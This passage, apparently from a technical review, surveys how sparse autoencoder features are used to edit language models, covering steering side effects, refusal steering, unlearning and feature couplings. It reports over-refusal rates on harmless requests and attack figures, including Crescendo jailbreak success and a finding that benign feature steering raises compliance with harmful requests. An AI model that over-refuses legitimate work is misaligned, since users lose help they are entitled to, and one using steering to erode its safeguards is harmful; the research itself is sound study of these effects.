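This variety is expected for copying, since a feature that helps copy both "apple" and "car" must make a different token more probable in each case. The same reasoning limits what the result means for debugging. An edit that stops flattery should remove different words from a comment on a poem than from a comment on a business plan, so it would score poorly on C even if it worked. Hoang and colleagues also removed features at their natural strength and looked at a single next token, whereas an engineer steering a whole answer usually applies a stronger edit over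 more tokens. They studied one layer of one model, with at most 64 contexts per feature.

An engineer loses the ability to extrapolate from a handful of outputs. An engineer who sees that removing a feature makes "brilliant" less likely in ten conversations still knows little about which tokens the removal will affect in an eleventh. The measure also helps explain why SHIFT had an easier task. With only two possible answers, an edit can only shift the output toward one or the other, by a larger or smaller amount.

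### Coffee, coffins and tennis

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (January 2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt repeated Anthropic's demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B with public SAEs, then looked for inputs on which the demonstrations failed. They reproduced the basic result. A coffee feature at layer 18 was active on text about coffee and inactive elsewhere. When they turned it up, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita, and when they turned it down, the model no longer named coffee as the part of a Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil.

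A feature at layer 29 was labeled "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". The researchers turned it down sharply and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The unedited model wrote "coffin", while the edited one wrote "casket". An engineer who had tested this edit on a hundred prompts about cafés would have missed this problem. Similarly, turning down a feature with a label about exposure to hazards removed the word "exposure" from an answer about camera settings.

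Other features depended on context in ways their labels did not suggest. One labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was active after phrases such as "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself. Layer 18 alone had five coffee features. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture, and found that the labels did not predict which feature responded most to which terms.

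The strength of an edit also mattered. Without steering, the model named baseball as its favorite sport. With a tennis feature at strength 1 it named soccer, and at strength 2 it named tennis. A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at strength 5 but a cup of hot tea at strengths 6 and 8. When the researchers turned up a feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" and asked for an example of a bird, the model named the American robin at every strength they tried.

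Ronge and colleagues chose these cases as warnings, so the cases don't show how common such failures are. The detour through soccer may mean very little, because the model picked its words partly at random and almost any small disturbance could switch it from one popular sport to another. The coffin case is stronger evidence, because the feature's activation and the effect of steering support the same explanation. The researchers recommend testing edits as regulators test drugs, by measuring benefits and side effects across varied populations without requiring a full account of the mechanism. For features, that would mean testing many prompts of many kinds and reporting a success rate for each kind.

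### A refusal feature on three test sets

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, report rates of this sort for features that make a model refuse requests. In June 2026, they released SAEs for the versions of Qwen3 that follow instructions. To find a refusal feature, they used an example in which a user asks how to hack into a secure computer and the assistant apologizes and declines. They looked for features that were active often and strongly during the refusal, and then added the chosen feature's decoder direction at every token after the first. Their aim was to make the model refuse everything, harmful or not. These are the refusal rates for the 4-billion-parameter model before and after steering:

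| Test set | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 68.5% → 95.0% | 3.2% → 51.6% |
| WildGuard | 40.5% → 54.9% | 4.4% → 30.7% |
| Mixed set | 76.0% → 93.0% | 0.8% → 28.5% |

The rates at which the model answered harmful requests differed between the sets before any steering, so the final rates alone exaggerate how unevenly the edit transferred. Relative reductions are a fairer comparison. On XSTest, the share of harmful requests that got an answer fell from 31.5% to 5.0%, a reduction of 84%. The reduction was 71% on the mixed set but only 24% on WildGuard. For the smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the reduction was also smallest on WildGuard, at 19%, compared with 41% on XSTest and 43% on the mixed set. An engineer who had tested the edit only on XSTest would have greatly overestimated its effect on WildGuard.

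He et al. suggest that the feature captures a kind of refusal that carries over better to some settings than to others, and leave the cause to future work. Their scoring may be part of the cause, since it counts any answer containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal and misses refusals worded differently. Steering with a random feature brought refusals of harmful requests close to zero, so the choice of feature mattered. This result also means that steering at this strength can disrupt the model's normal refusals, whatever the feature represents.

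The edit would be a poor repair for a model that answers harmful requests. In the larger model, refusals rose by more percentage points on harmless requests than on harmful ones in all three sets. The feature seems to make the model refuse more often without making it better at deciding which requests to refuse.

### Detecting a concept in another language without controlling it

A company with users in many countries would like to find a fault in English and fix it in every language. Many features respond to a concept in several languages, so editing one seems like a possible way to do this. Ronge and colleagues studied a coffee feature at layer 18 that was also active on German and Japanese translations of their English text. Their main steering examples are all in English, so the translations show that the feature detects coffee in other languages but don't show whether steering it works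 there.

An SAE's encoder detects a feature, but engineers use the feature's decoder direction to change the model's behavior. SAE training does not reward finding a direction that later layers use, let alone one they use in every language. A feature could be active whenever a text mentions coffee, in any language, while the model relies on something else to choose its next word. Or the model might use the feature in English but have a second route to the same behavior in German, which would keep working after an engineer removed the feature.

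Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, tested this on features that seem to start a translation. Small models sometimes comment on a text instead of translating it, and earlier work had linked a few features in Gemma 2 to starting the translation. The researchers searched for such features in four settings that varied the language of the instruction, the source and the result. In two of the settings, neither the source nor the result was in English. A feature passed the search if it was active in most examples and removing it shifted the model's internal state in nearly the same direction each time. In Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, 22 features in each model passed in all four settings.

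The researchers then doubled each feature's activation or set it to zero, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality. A feature that controls translation should raise the score when doubled and lower it when set to zero. Only one feature in each model clearly did both. In Gemma 2, doubling that feature raised the score in all 23 language pairs tested, by between 1.0 and 7.5 points, and setting it to zero lowered the score in all 23. Without either change, the model failed to produce a translation from English into Chinese 35.6% of the time. Doubling the feature reduced the failure rate to 21.9%, and setting it to zero increased the rate to 52.9%.

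The other 21 features in each model had small or inconsistent effects even in the settings where the search had found them, so the new language does not explain why they individually lacked the expected control. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether some of them work in combination.

A month later, a team with some of the same members got much better results with negation. In *“Not” is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) looked for a single feature in each of three models that could add or remove a "not" while the model translated a sentence. They picked each feature by steering with it on English sentences, then tested it on 100 new sentences per language, with verbs they had not used before. A translation counted as a success only if it reversed the meaning, kept the rest of the content, stayed in the right language and did not break down into repetition.

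In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 9B, the English feature succeeded at least 91% of the time in English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese. In Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used in the search, it succeeded at least 86.9% of the time. It also worked on longer, more natural sentences. Dense steering with a direction from English examples did about as well, so the result is stronger evidence that languages share directions for negation than that SAEs have a particular advantage.

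The outcomes probably differ partly because of how the researchers chose the features. They selected the translation features mainly for being active in several languages, whereas the negation features had already been shown to control the output in one language. Negation may also be an unusually easy case, since nearly every sentence is either negative or not, while a fault such as flattery has no such clear opposite.

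Even the negation features worked less well on some inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen feature removed negation from only 57.1% of the Vietnamese test sentences, compared with 91.0% of the English ones. The researchers note that the feature was active less often on Vietnamese, which may explain the difference. Any such link must be indirect, because they steered by adding or subtracting a direction, which works the same way whether or not the feature is active. The low activity may be a sign that the model represents Vietnamese negation partly elsewhere. On the natural sentences, the same feature removed negation at least 91.6% of the time in every language, but added it only 62.9% of the time in Chinese. Results on one set of sentences were therefore a poor guide to results on another, even within one language.

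Whether an edit works can also depend on which languages it is meant to switch between. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), interventions at one layer switched a model's output into English in 76 to 97% of cases, but almost never switched it from one closely related language to another. The direction towards English may reflect a general default that has no equivalent between closely related languages.

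The SAE's training data may partly explain such gaps. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that an SAE trained only on English learns features for what is common in English and represents other languages poorly, which makes steering in those languages brittle. An engineer could address that by training a new SAE on more languages. But training data cannot fully explain the gaps, because the translation feature in Gemma 2 came from an SAE trained mainly on English text and still worked in all 23 combinations.

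## Measuring what else an edit changes

After fixing a bug, programmers rerun regression tests, which check that the parts of the program they did not mean to change still work. An edited language model needs such tests even more, because any later layer may use the direction the engineer changed. A full test covers unrelated capabilities, harmless requests that resemble the fault, and the quality of the text, and it includes a comparison edit of equal strength.

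### What each part of the test can catch

An edit can change many of a model's answers without much change in its benchmark scores, the usual check on unrelated capabilities. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used SAE features to make models refuse harmful requests, then tested the edited models on 100 harmless exam questions. In a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, the edit changed 41.3% of the answers, but accuracy on MMLU-Pro, the source of 70 of the questions, only went from 27.1% to 27.5%. The model had gained about as many right answers as it lost, and switching from one wrong option to another does not affect the score. Engineers should therefore count changed answers as well as correct ones.

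Requests similar to those that trigger the fault should be tested separately. Ding and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. One harmful request asks how to disguise a backer's dubious cash as many small donations to a film's crowdfunding campaign, and its partner asks how independent filmmakers build real support for such a campaign. If the edited model refuses both, it has only learned to avoid crowdfunding. An edit can also affect a related fault, as when Anthropic steered against one social bias and shifted a different one.

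Text quality matters because a model that no longer writes usable answers can still score as safe. Ding and colleagues also tested CorrSteer-A, a rival method that adds features whose activation tends to accompany refusals. On one set of harmful requests, it cut the share of harmful answers from 49.1% to zero, but every answer was empty, repetitive or otherwise unusable. AxBench guards against this by grading fluency separately. Multiple-choice tests can't reveal the problem because the model only has to pick a letter.

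Any sufficiently large change to a model's activations disturbs the model, so the test also needs a control edit that moves the activations equally far in a direction unrelated to the fault. If the control repairs the fault just as well, the chosen feature had little to do with the repair, and if it does just as much damage, the damage comes from the size of the change. It is easy to choose a control that is too weak. Ding and colleagues set 14 random features to zero in a 4-billion-parameter model as a control, which changed only 1% of the exam answers. But each of their SAEs for that model has 20,480 features, of which about 128 are active on a given token, so a random feature is active on less than 1% of tokens on average, and setting it to zero usually does nothing.

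The engineer also needs to know whether a simpler method would achieve the same result with fewer side effects. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, found that the apparent advantage of SAE edits in precision over dense steering can reverse when the dense steering is applied at the same layer.

### Safer but less capable

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024), an early study of refusal, included most of these checks. The researchers used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training. They asked it for a manual on making Molotov cocktails and collected the features, fewer than 100, that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped candidates from this set to 12 while the model responded to 250 test prompts, and chose the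 feature that most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests.

The table compares two settings of that feature with the unedited model and with a system prompt, a standing instruction that told the model to consider safety before answering. The refusal rates are for WildGuard, a test set that includes elaborately disguised requests. Crescendo is an attack that spreads a harmful request over several conversation turns, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

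| Measure | No edit | System prompt | Clamp to 10 | Clamp to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

At the stronger setting, the model refused nearly every harmful request, but also two-thirds of the harmless ones. Its MMLU score fell by almost half (guessing among the four options would give about 25%), and its GSM8K score fell by more than half. The milder setting, which O'Brien and colleagues recommend for balanced use, still lowered the MMLU score by 10 points and the GSM8K score by 12.5.

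The edited model lost accuracy on benchmarks, even in subjects unrelated to danger, such as mathematics. On MMLU, it had become much more likely to pick option C. The researchers found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so excessive refusal does not explain the losses.

To see whether refusal was a special case, O'Brien and colleagues amplified a feature for Western philosophy, which they had found in the same Molotov cocktail refusal. Benchmark scores fell at least as much, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to be a general result of forcing one feature to a high value on every token, rather than a trade-off between safety and ability. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern under a milder clamp. Its refusals of harmful WildGuard requests rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, and its MMLU score fell from 68.0% to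 59.1%.

The system prompt barely lowered benchmark scores and stopped more Crescendo attacks than clamping the feature at either strength. But it was less effective against WildGuard's disguised requests, and it caused more needless refusals than the stronger clamp (55.2% versus 45.6%) on XSTest's harmless prompts, which only sound dangerous.

### REINS and the gate

Ding and colleagues published a more careful editing method in August 2026. For each prompt, the unedited model first writes the start of an answer, which the user never sees. Attribution identifies the features that most support this start, and the software sets them to zero throughout the real answer. It also adds a fixed set of refusal features, but only to the first eight tokens. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, this meant zeroing 12 features and adding two.

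A second version, REINS-Gate, averages the prompt's feature activations and measures how closely they match a pattern typical of harmful prompts. It applies the edit only if the match exceeds a threshold.

The researchers wrote 900 harmful requests hidden in plausible tasks, such as screenplays and security assessments, and kept a third of them for the final test. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

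| Measure | No edit | REINS | REINS-Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to harmful requests | 90.3% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| Clear refusals of harmful requests | 3.7% | 63.7% | 62.7% |
| Refusals of the matched harmless requests | 3.7% | 22.3% | 4.7% |
| Exam answers changed | 0% | 26.4% | 0.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 50.0% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.25 | 3.15 | 7.22 |

Without the gate, the edit does the same kind of harm to general performance that O'Brien and colleagues reported. The fall on MMLU-Pro looks modest, but the MT-Bench score, which depends on whole written answers, more than halved. On IFEval, the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction fell from 41.7% to 21.4%. Ding and colleagues include a baseline named after O'Brien's approach, but it suppresses 40 features instead of amplifying one, so its poor results are weak evidence about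 the 2024 edit.

The gate prevents nearly all of the damage the edit does on harmless prompts. O'Brien and colleagues had proposed steering only when necessary, and the idea works well here. But the gate only makes the edit run less often, and the edit is just as damaging whenever it runs. The gate opened on 99.3% of the harmful test prompts and 4.33% of the matched harmless ones. If the software had simply sent a standard refusal whenever the gate opened, the model would have answered fewer than 1% of the harmful requests, compared with the 26.7% that received a harmful answer. At most about 8% of the matched harmless requests would have been refused. In this test, the features were more useful for recognizing harmful prompts than for changing the answers.

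The researchers set the gate with prompts from the same collection as the test, so it is uncertain how well the gate would recognize unfamiliar kinds of harmful prompts. A gate also helps less with a fault such as flattery, which can occur in any conversation. The edit was weaker in other models. In Gemma 3 1B, harmful answers fell only from 82.0% to 51.7%, while the share of unusable text rose from 0.3% to 8.0%.

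### Removing knowledge

Side effects are easier to measure in unlearning, where an edit is meant to remove a body of facts, because a test can cover both the facts that should be removed and the facts that should stay. The usual test for the facts that should be removed is WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology.

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) first tests a single feature in Gemma 2B that responds to evolution, mutation and natural selection. The unedited model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats correctly with a probability above 0.99. Setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference. The right answer's probability began to fall only when the researchers clamped the feature to about −10 wherever it was active, and by −20 the model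 gave a wrong answer with equally high probability. Even at −30, the model still correctly answered every unrelated exam question it had answered correctly before.

To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers used only questions that the model had answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. The edit changed the model's answer to the bat question in 19 of the 24 orders. With other features and questions, the number ranged from 2 to 24, so testing an edit with only one order could be badly misleading.

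Editing one feature removes only a little knowledge. When Farrell and colleagues edited 10 to 50 features at once in Gemma 2 2B, they could remove as much as RMU, an established method that fine-tunes the weights to scramble the model's activations on hazardous text. At similar levels of forgetting, the SAE edits did more damage than RMU to answers about history, geography and other unrelated subjects, but they seemed to do less damage to the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

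The comparison edit set a random feature to the same large negative value whenever a chosen biology feature became active, which is a stricter test than zeroing random features. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge than editing the biology feature itself and did more harm to performance on general text, so the direction mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well as the biology feature's own, apparently because the feature's encoder was detecting biology questions and almost any large change to the activations was then enough to spoil the answer.

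Later work has mostly changed when the edit applies. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, monitored ten biology features in Gemma 2 2B. When any of them exceeded a small threshold, they clamped one other feature, labeled as refusal-related, to −500. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 58.6% to 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, whereas RMU lowered it to 31.5%. But accuracy on the retained subjects also fell, from 57.1% to 53.5%, while under RMU it rose to 58.3%.

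Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two results in one score by multiplying the share of above-chance accuracy the model keeps on the subjects meant to be preserved by the share it loses on the subject meant to be removed. Their edit scored 0.82 and RMU scored 0.81. A developer who cared mainly about side effects would still choose RMU, which is a reason to report the two shares separately. Both edited models produced gibberish when the researchers attacked them with adversarial text, so neither edit had produced a model that writes normally but lacks the knowledge.

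Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, judge the whole prompt instead of each token. Their method computes

ρ = (tokens on which at least one chosen feature is active) / (all tokens in the prompt)

If ρ exceeds a threshold, the method clamps all the chosen features to a negative value on every token. Otherwise, it changes nothing. The researchers set the threshold at the 95th percentile for Wikipedia text, so about one in twenty ordinary passages would also trigger the edit.

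In the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 2B, the edited model still correctly answered 29.6% of the WMDP-Bio questions it had reliably got right before. The figure was 50.0% with RMU and 59.2% with Farrell and colleagues' method. On 305 unrelated questions, the model kept 99.3% of its correct answers, about the same as with RMU, and its MT-Bench score did not fall. This is the best result for SAE features in this line of work. But the unrelated questions covered history, geography, computer science and human aging, and left out ordinary biology, where a gate triggered by biology features is most likely to open by mistake. The few correct answers the model lost were all about human aging, the closest of the four subjects to biology.

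Narrower targets are harder to remove. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (September 2026) tried to make three small models forget particular fictional authors while remembering others. The researchers had taught the models about all the authors in the same style, so the facts to remove closely resembled the facts to keep. Standard SAE features did poorly, and the models lost much of their general usefulness as they forgot. For each author, the researchers divided a feature's contribution to activations on text about that author by its contribution on other text. This ratio averaged only about 1.9 for the five best features.

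Zehavi and colleagues trace part of the problem to the SAE's training. Suppose an activation is a sum of uncorrelated concepts. Let Eⱼ be the average squared length of what concept j adds, and Cⱼ the share of it that the SAE captures. The squared reconstruction error is then

Σⱼ Eⱼ (1 − Cⱼ)

If a general concept has an E of 300 and a single author has an E of 1, capturing another 10% of the concept lowers the error by 30, while capturing another 10% of the author lowers it by only 0.1. Giving the author a separate feature therefore does little to reduce the training error. In the Qwen model, the researchers compared the main directions of the background activations with what remained of the target's activations once those directions were removed. The variance differed by a factor of about 329.

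Their remedy is to train a new SAE with an extra loss that trains it to give similar features to different phrasings of facts about one author and different features to the rest of the text. The average ratio rose from 1.9 to 24.5, and the trade-off between forgetting and usefulness became competitive with RMU. The drawback is that the new SAE is trained for one repair, whereas SAEs are appealing for debugging because engineers can look up many faults in the same one. Like the other SAE methods here, this method leaves the knowledge in the weights and only filters it while the model runs.

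### Predicting side effects before the edit

All of these tests come after the edit, and running them for every candidate feature takes a lot of compute. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (June 2026), Duan studied whether easily computed statistics about a feature can predict how cleanly it will steer. The study covers 300 features in each of four models (GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B). Duan used public SAEs and left out features that were almost never or almost always active.

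Duan added each feature's decoder direction, with a strength of 1, to the activation of the last token in passages of 48 tokens from Wikipedia. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some were random, and some barely activated it or not at all. The first measure, stability, is whether the edit changes the output in the same way each time:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |cos(Δℓᵢ, Δℓ̄)|

Here Δℓᵢ is the change in the logits in passage i, Δℓ̄ is the average change over all n passages, and cos is their cosine similarity. Suppose an edit raises the logit for "rain" by 1 in three passages, lowers it by 1 in a fourth, and changes nothing else. The average change is +0.5, and the four cosines are 1, 1, 1 and −1. S is 1 because all the changes lie on one line. Duan also computed a signed version without the absolute value, which gives 0.5 in this example.

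The second measure, collateral, counts how many other features move. Duan ran a second SAE one to four layers further on and watched a fixed panel of its frequently active features:

collateral = C / (E + ε)

C is the average number of panel features whose activation changes by more than 0.05, E is the average length of Δℓᵢ, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by E prevents a feature from scoring as clean merely because it has no effect. An edit that moves 12 panel features with an effect of size 4 gets the same score, 3, as one that moves 6 with an effect of size 2.

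Duan computed the predictors before making any edit, and they fall into four groups:

- **Geometry:** the lengths of the feature's encoder and decoder vectors, and how crowded the decoder direction is, measured by its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbors.
- **Activation:** how often and how strongly the feature is active.
- **Co-activation:** how many other features tend to be active at the same time.
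- **Direct effect on the logits:** how much the decoder direction would change the token scores if it skipped the remaining layers.

The first-order approximation used in attribution suggests why crowding might matter. A small edit of strength α along the decoder direction d changes the activation of a later feature j by about α gⱼ · d, where gⱼ is the gradient of that activation. A direction that overlaps with many gⱼ will therefore change many features.

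Duan fitted a linear model to most of the features and used it to rank the others, repeating this until every feature had been left out once. The main version used every predictor except activation strength. Its rank correlation with the measured values (1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a useless one) was 0.40 to 0.59 for signed stability and 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of panel features moved. This was much better than ranking by how often or how strongly a feature is active. But the model failed to predict the absolute version of stability in Gemma, where the correlation was 0.03, and no single predictor was best everywhere. For example, crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2-small, while the direct effect on the logits best predicted collateral in Pythia and Llama.

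A decent correlation does not guarantee that an engineer who follows the ranking will end up with better features. For a practical test, Duan trained the predictor on one set of features to estimate

Q = z(S) − z(log(1 + collateral))

where z rescales each measure to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among features left out of the training, those with the highest predicted Q formed a "clean" group and those with the lowest a "messy" one. Each group had 25 to 32 features, and Duan tried to match the groups on the expected size of their effects. Steering with them on new passages gave these averages:

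| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral, clean and messy | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.486 and 4.010 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.682 and 0.707 | Stability |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 and 0.214 | 0.433 and 0.450 | Collateral |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 and 0.212 | 0.209 and 0.281 | Collateral |

The prediction improved both measures only in GPT-2-small, the second-smallest model, and even there the collateral result was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Gemma, collateral was only 4% lower in the clean group than in the messy group. Llama's result is more useful. Edits with clean features moved roughly 2.7 panel features, about a quarter fewer than the roughly 3.6 moved by edits with messy features, and the effects were almost the same size in the two groups.

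Llama's stability is the more worrying number for debugging. At a cosine of 0.22, only about 5% of an effect's squared length lies along the average direction. Even with a feature from the clean group, an engineer who knew an edit's average effect would know little about its effect in a particular passage. Hoang and colleagues found similarly varied effects when they removed features from Gemma 2 2B. Part of the difference between models may come from the depth of the edit. Duan edited Pythia just before its last layer but edited Llama halfway through its 32 layers, so the surrounding text could alter the result during far more of Llama's remaining computation.

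When Duan replaced Llama's SAEs of about 32,000 features with ones of about 128,000, the predictions still beat the simple baselines, but the practical benefit became less reliable. The benefit was now in stability instead of collateral, and it appeared only with a predictor based on the direct effect on the logits.

Duan's main experiments used a single steering strength, and doubling it in a check on GPT-2-small shrank the advantage in collateral. Engineers often use much higher strengths and steer at every token instead of only the last. Measuring side effects with another SAE also misses any change that falls in its reconstruction error or outside the panel. It also counts some changes that the engineer wants, since turning up a coffee feature should change later features for coffee. Duan did not test the edited models on exams or conversations, so nobody yet knows whether using a feature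 from the clean group would have prevented Phi-3 Mini's losses in mathematics.

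## Couplings between features and their causes

Testing can show that editing one behavior changed another, but preventing this requires knowing the cause. A feature or behavior is coupled to another when changing it also changes the other. Some couplings arise because the model uses the same internal mechanisms for both behaviors, and a better SAE won't remove these. Others arise because a single SAE feature mixes things that the model keeps separate. A better SAE, or a better way of building the edit, could then separate them.

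### Two kinds of repetition in Qwen3 8B

The Qwen team found a coupling between faulty and normal repetition when it studied endless loops in Qwen3 8B. The features it linked to the loops stayed near zero in an ordinary answer, but in a faulty one they rose sharply when the loop began and remained high. The same features were also highly active when a user asked the model to repeat a request before answering it, and when the model copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. The team had expected loops to have different features from normal repetition (*Qwen-Scope*).

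Suppressing the features might therefore have stopped the model from repeating things when it should, so the team chose not to suppress them in training. The team's evidence for this risk is the overlap in activation, illustrated with two conversations. It is unclear how much suppression would have reduced normal repetition.

The model may use a single mechanism for both requested copying and loops, and loop when that mechanism fails to stop. In that case, the coupling is in the model. Or the model may represent loops and requested copying separately, while the SAE has only one set of features for both. To test this, an engineer could look for a direction that separates the two, then steer along it. If the loops stopped and requested copying still worked, the coupling would come from the SAE.

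### Social biases and political opinions

Anthropic measured couplings more systematically in its October 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 features from the largest dictionary, most of them related to social bias or political ideology. They steered with each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20. Accuracy on general knowledge questions declined least between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply outside that range, so the researchers looked for other effects only within it.

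Increasing the strength of a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age. Over the same range, a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points and the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers changed the anti-immigration share by only 3.9 points. Someone choosing between these two features by label to change the model's answers on immigration would have picked the one with the smaller effect.

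Couplings can also be useful, because one edit may reduce several related faults. Raising a feature for multiple perspectives from 0 to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

The measurements were noisy because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question. They also steered the model while it processed the question, so some of the effects may come from a change in how the model interpreted it.

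To compare steering with prompting, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, told the model to hold a particular opinion on abortion and then asked it about immigration. The model gave anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when the prompt was generally in favor of abortion rights, and 51.45% of the time when it was generally against abortion. This test didn't use an SAE, so the two opinions are coupled in the model itself, perhaps because they often occur together in its training text.

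The link is complicated, however. A prompt strongly in favor of abortion rights led to 40.85% anti-immigration answers, far more than the milder prompt on the same side. Prompts against immigration produced about 51% anti-abortion answers. Anthropic treats 50% as neutral, so part of the shift may be a move towards indifference. The prompting result also does not explain why the abortion feature had a larger effect than the immigration feature. The immigration feature may have had too narrow a subject.

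As another check, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, used five dense steering methods to make three small models refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias, and then tested behaviors they had not targeted. They summarized the results as the root-mean-square change on the other tests, so that gains and losses do not cancel out. Every method had substantial effects outside its target. Weakening refusal often worsened judgments of everyday morality, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another.

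None of these methods uses an SAE, so SAEs can't be the only source of couplings. But a dense direction can mix concepts too. If the truthful examples used to compute it are also more formal, the direction will include formality. A coupling that appears with prompting, dense steering and SAE features probably comes from the model, while one that appears with only one method may come from that method.

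Couplings can also undermine safety. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering with harmless SAE features can make models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

### Overlapping directions

The simplest cause is geometric. Suppose features A and B have decoder directions of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.3. Adding 10 units of A raises the reading along B's direction by

10 × 0.3 = 3

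If B's reading was 0 and its activation threshold is 2, the edit switches B on, even though nothing in the text would have activated it. A real SAE computes the reading with B's encoder weights, which may point in a slightly different direction from its decoder weights, but the principle is the same.

An overlap of 0.3 is large for unrelated features. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Adding 10 units along one would change the reading along the other by 0.16, and it would take about 130 units to reach the threshold of 2. Overlap therefore matters most between related features and in very strong edits.

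An engineer can cancel a known overlap between features A and B by subtracting some of B's decoder direction from the edit. Suppose the unit decoder directions a and b have a dot product of 0.3, and the edit adds 11 units of a − 0.3b. The reading along A rises by 11 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), or about 10, and the reading along B does not change, because 11 × (0.3 − 0.3) = 0. If the behavior associated with B still changes, this overlap is not the cause.

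Evidence suggests that overlap explains only some couplings. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) trained SAEs on data with controlled correlations between concepts. Each feature responded to at most one concept. Even when concepts were distributed uniformly, steering with a feature generally affected many of them, although different features acted on separate parts of the activation space. Checking for overlap or looking at what activates each feature would have missed these couplings.

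*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a similar mismatch, in which two features can push a model's text towards the same subject without having similar decoder directions. Starting from a wedding feature in a small Gemma model, the researchers looked for related features in two ways. A search for similar decoder directions found seven, including "wife", "husband" and "siblings". A search for similar effects on the model's text found 16, including "venue", "photography" and "in-laws", and 11 of these had not appeared in the first search. The counts are rough because the researchers judged by eye which features were related.

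Duan found that crowded directions best predicted side effects in GPT-2-small but not in every model, which is consistent with this mixed evidence. Where overlap matters, it may come from the model, which can store concepts in overlapping directions (superposition), or from an SAE that has learned the directions inaccurately.

### One feature with several functions

A feature can also take part in more than one operation. Most of the pointer-like features that Hoang and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B each belonged to a single task, such as copying or translating, but a few appeared in several. Editing one of these few to correct a translation error could also disturb copying.

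Recurrence was greater in TopK SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs, which have a nested design, than in ReLU SAEs. All three were the same size and used the same layer, so at least some of the difference must come from the SAEs. The remaining recurrence could reflect real reuse inside the model, since copying and translation both involve finding the relevant word in the prompt.

A feature can also activate on one kind of text and make the model write another. Chalnev and colleagues studied a feature in Gemma 2 2B that activates on the name of a month, but only when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with this feature made the model write the digits of years, because a year often comes next in such dates. Another feature activates on the word "say" and makes features for "hello" more active.

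The researchers call the month feature a cherry-picked example, and its connection to years makes sense in hindsight. But someone who turned the feature down to remove unwanted dates might also remove years that should stay. The coupling here probably comes from the model itself, since linking a day and month to the year that follows is useful for prediction. A larger dictionary might separate the month from the prediction of a year, but the model would still need to connect the two.

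### Absorption and splitting

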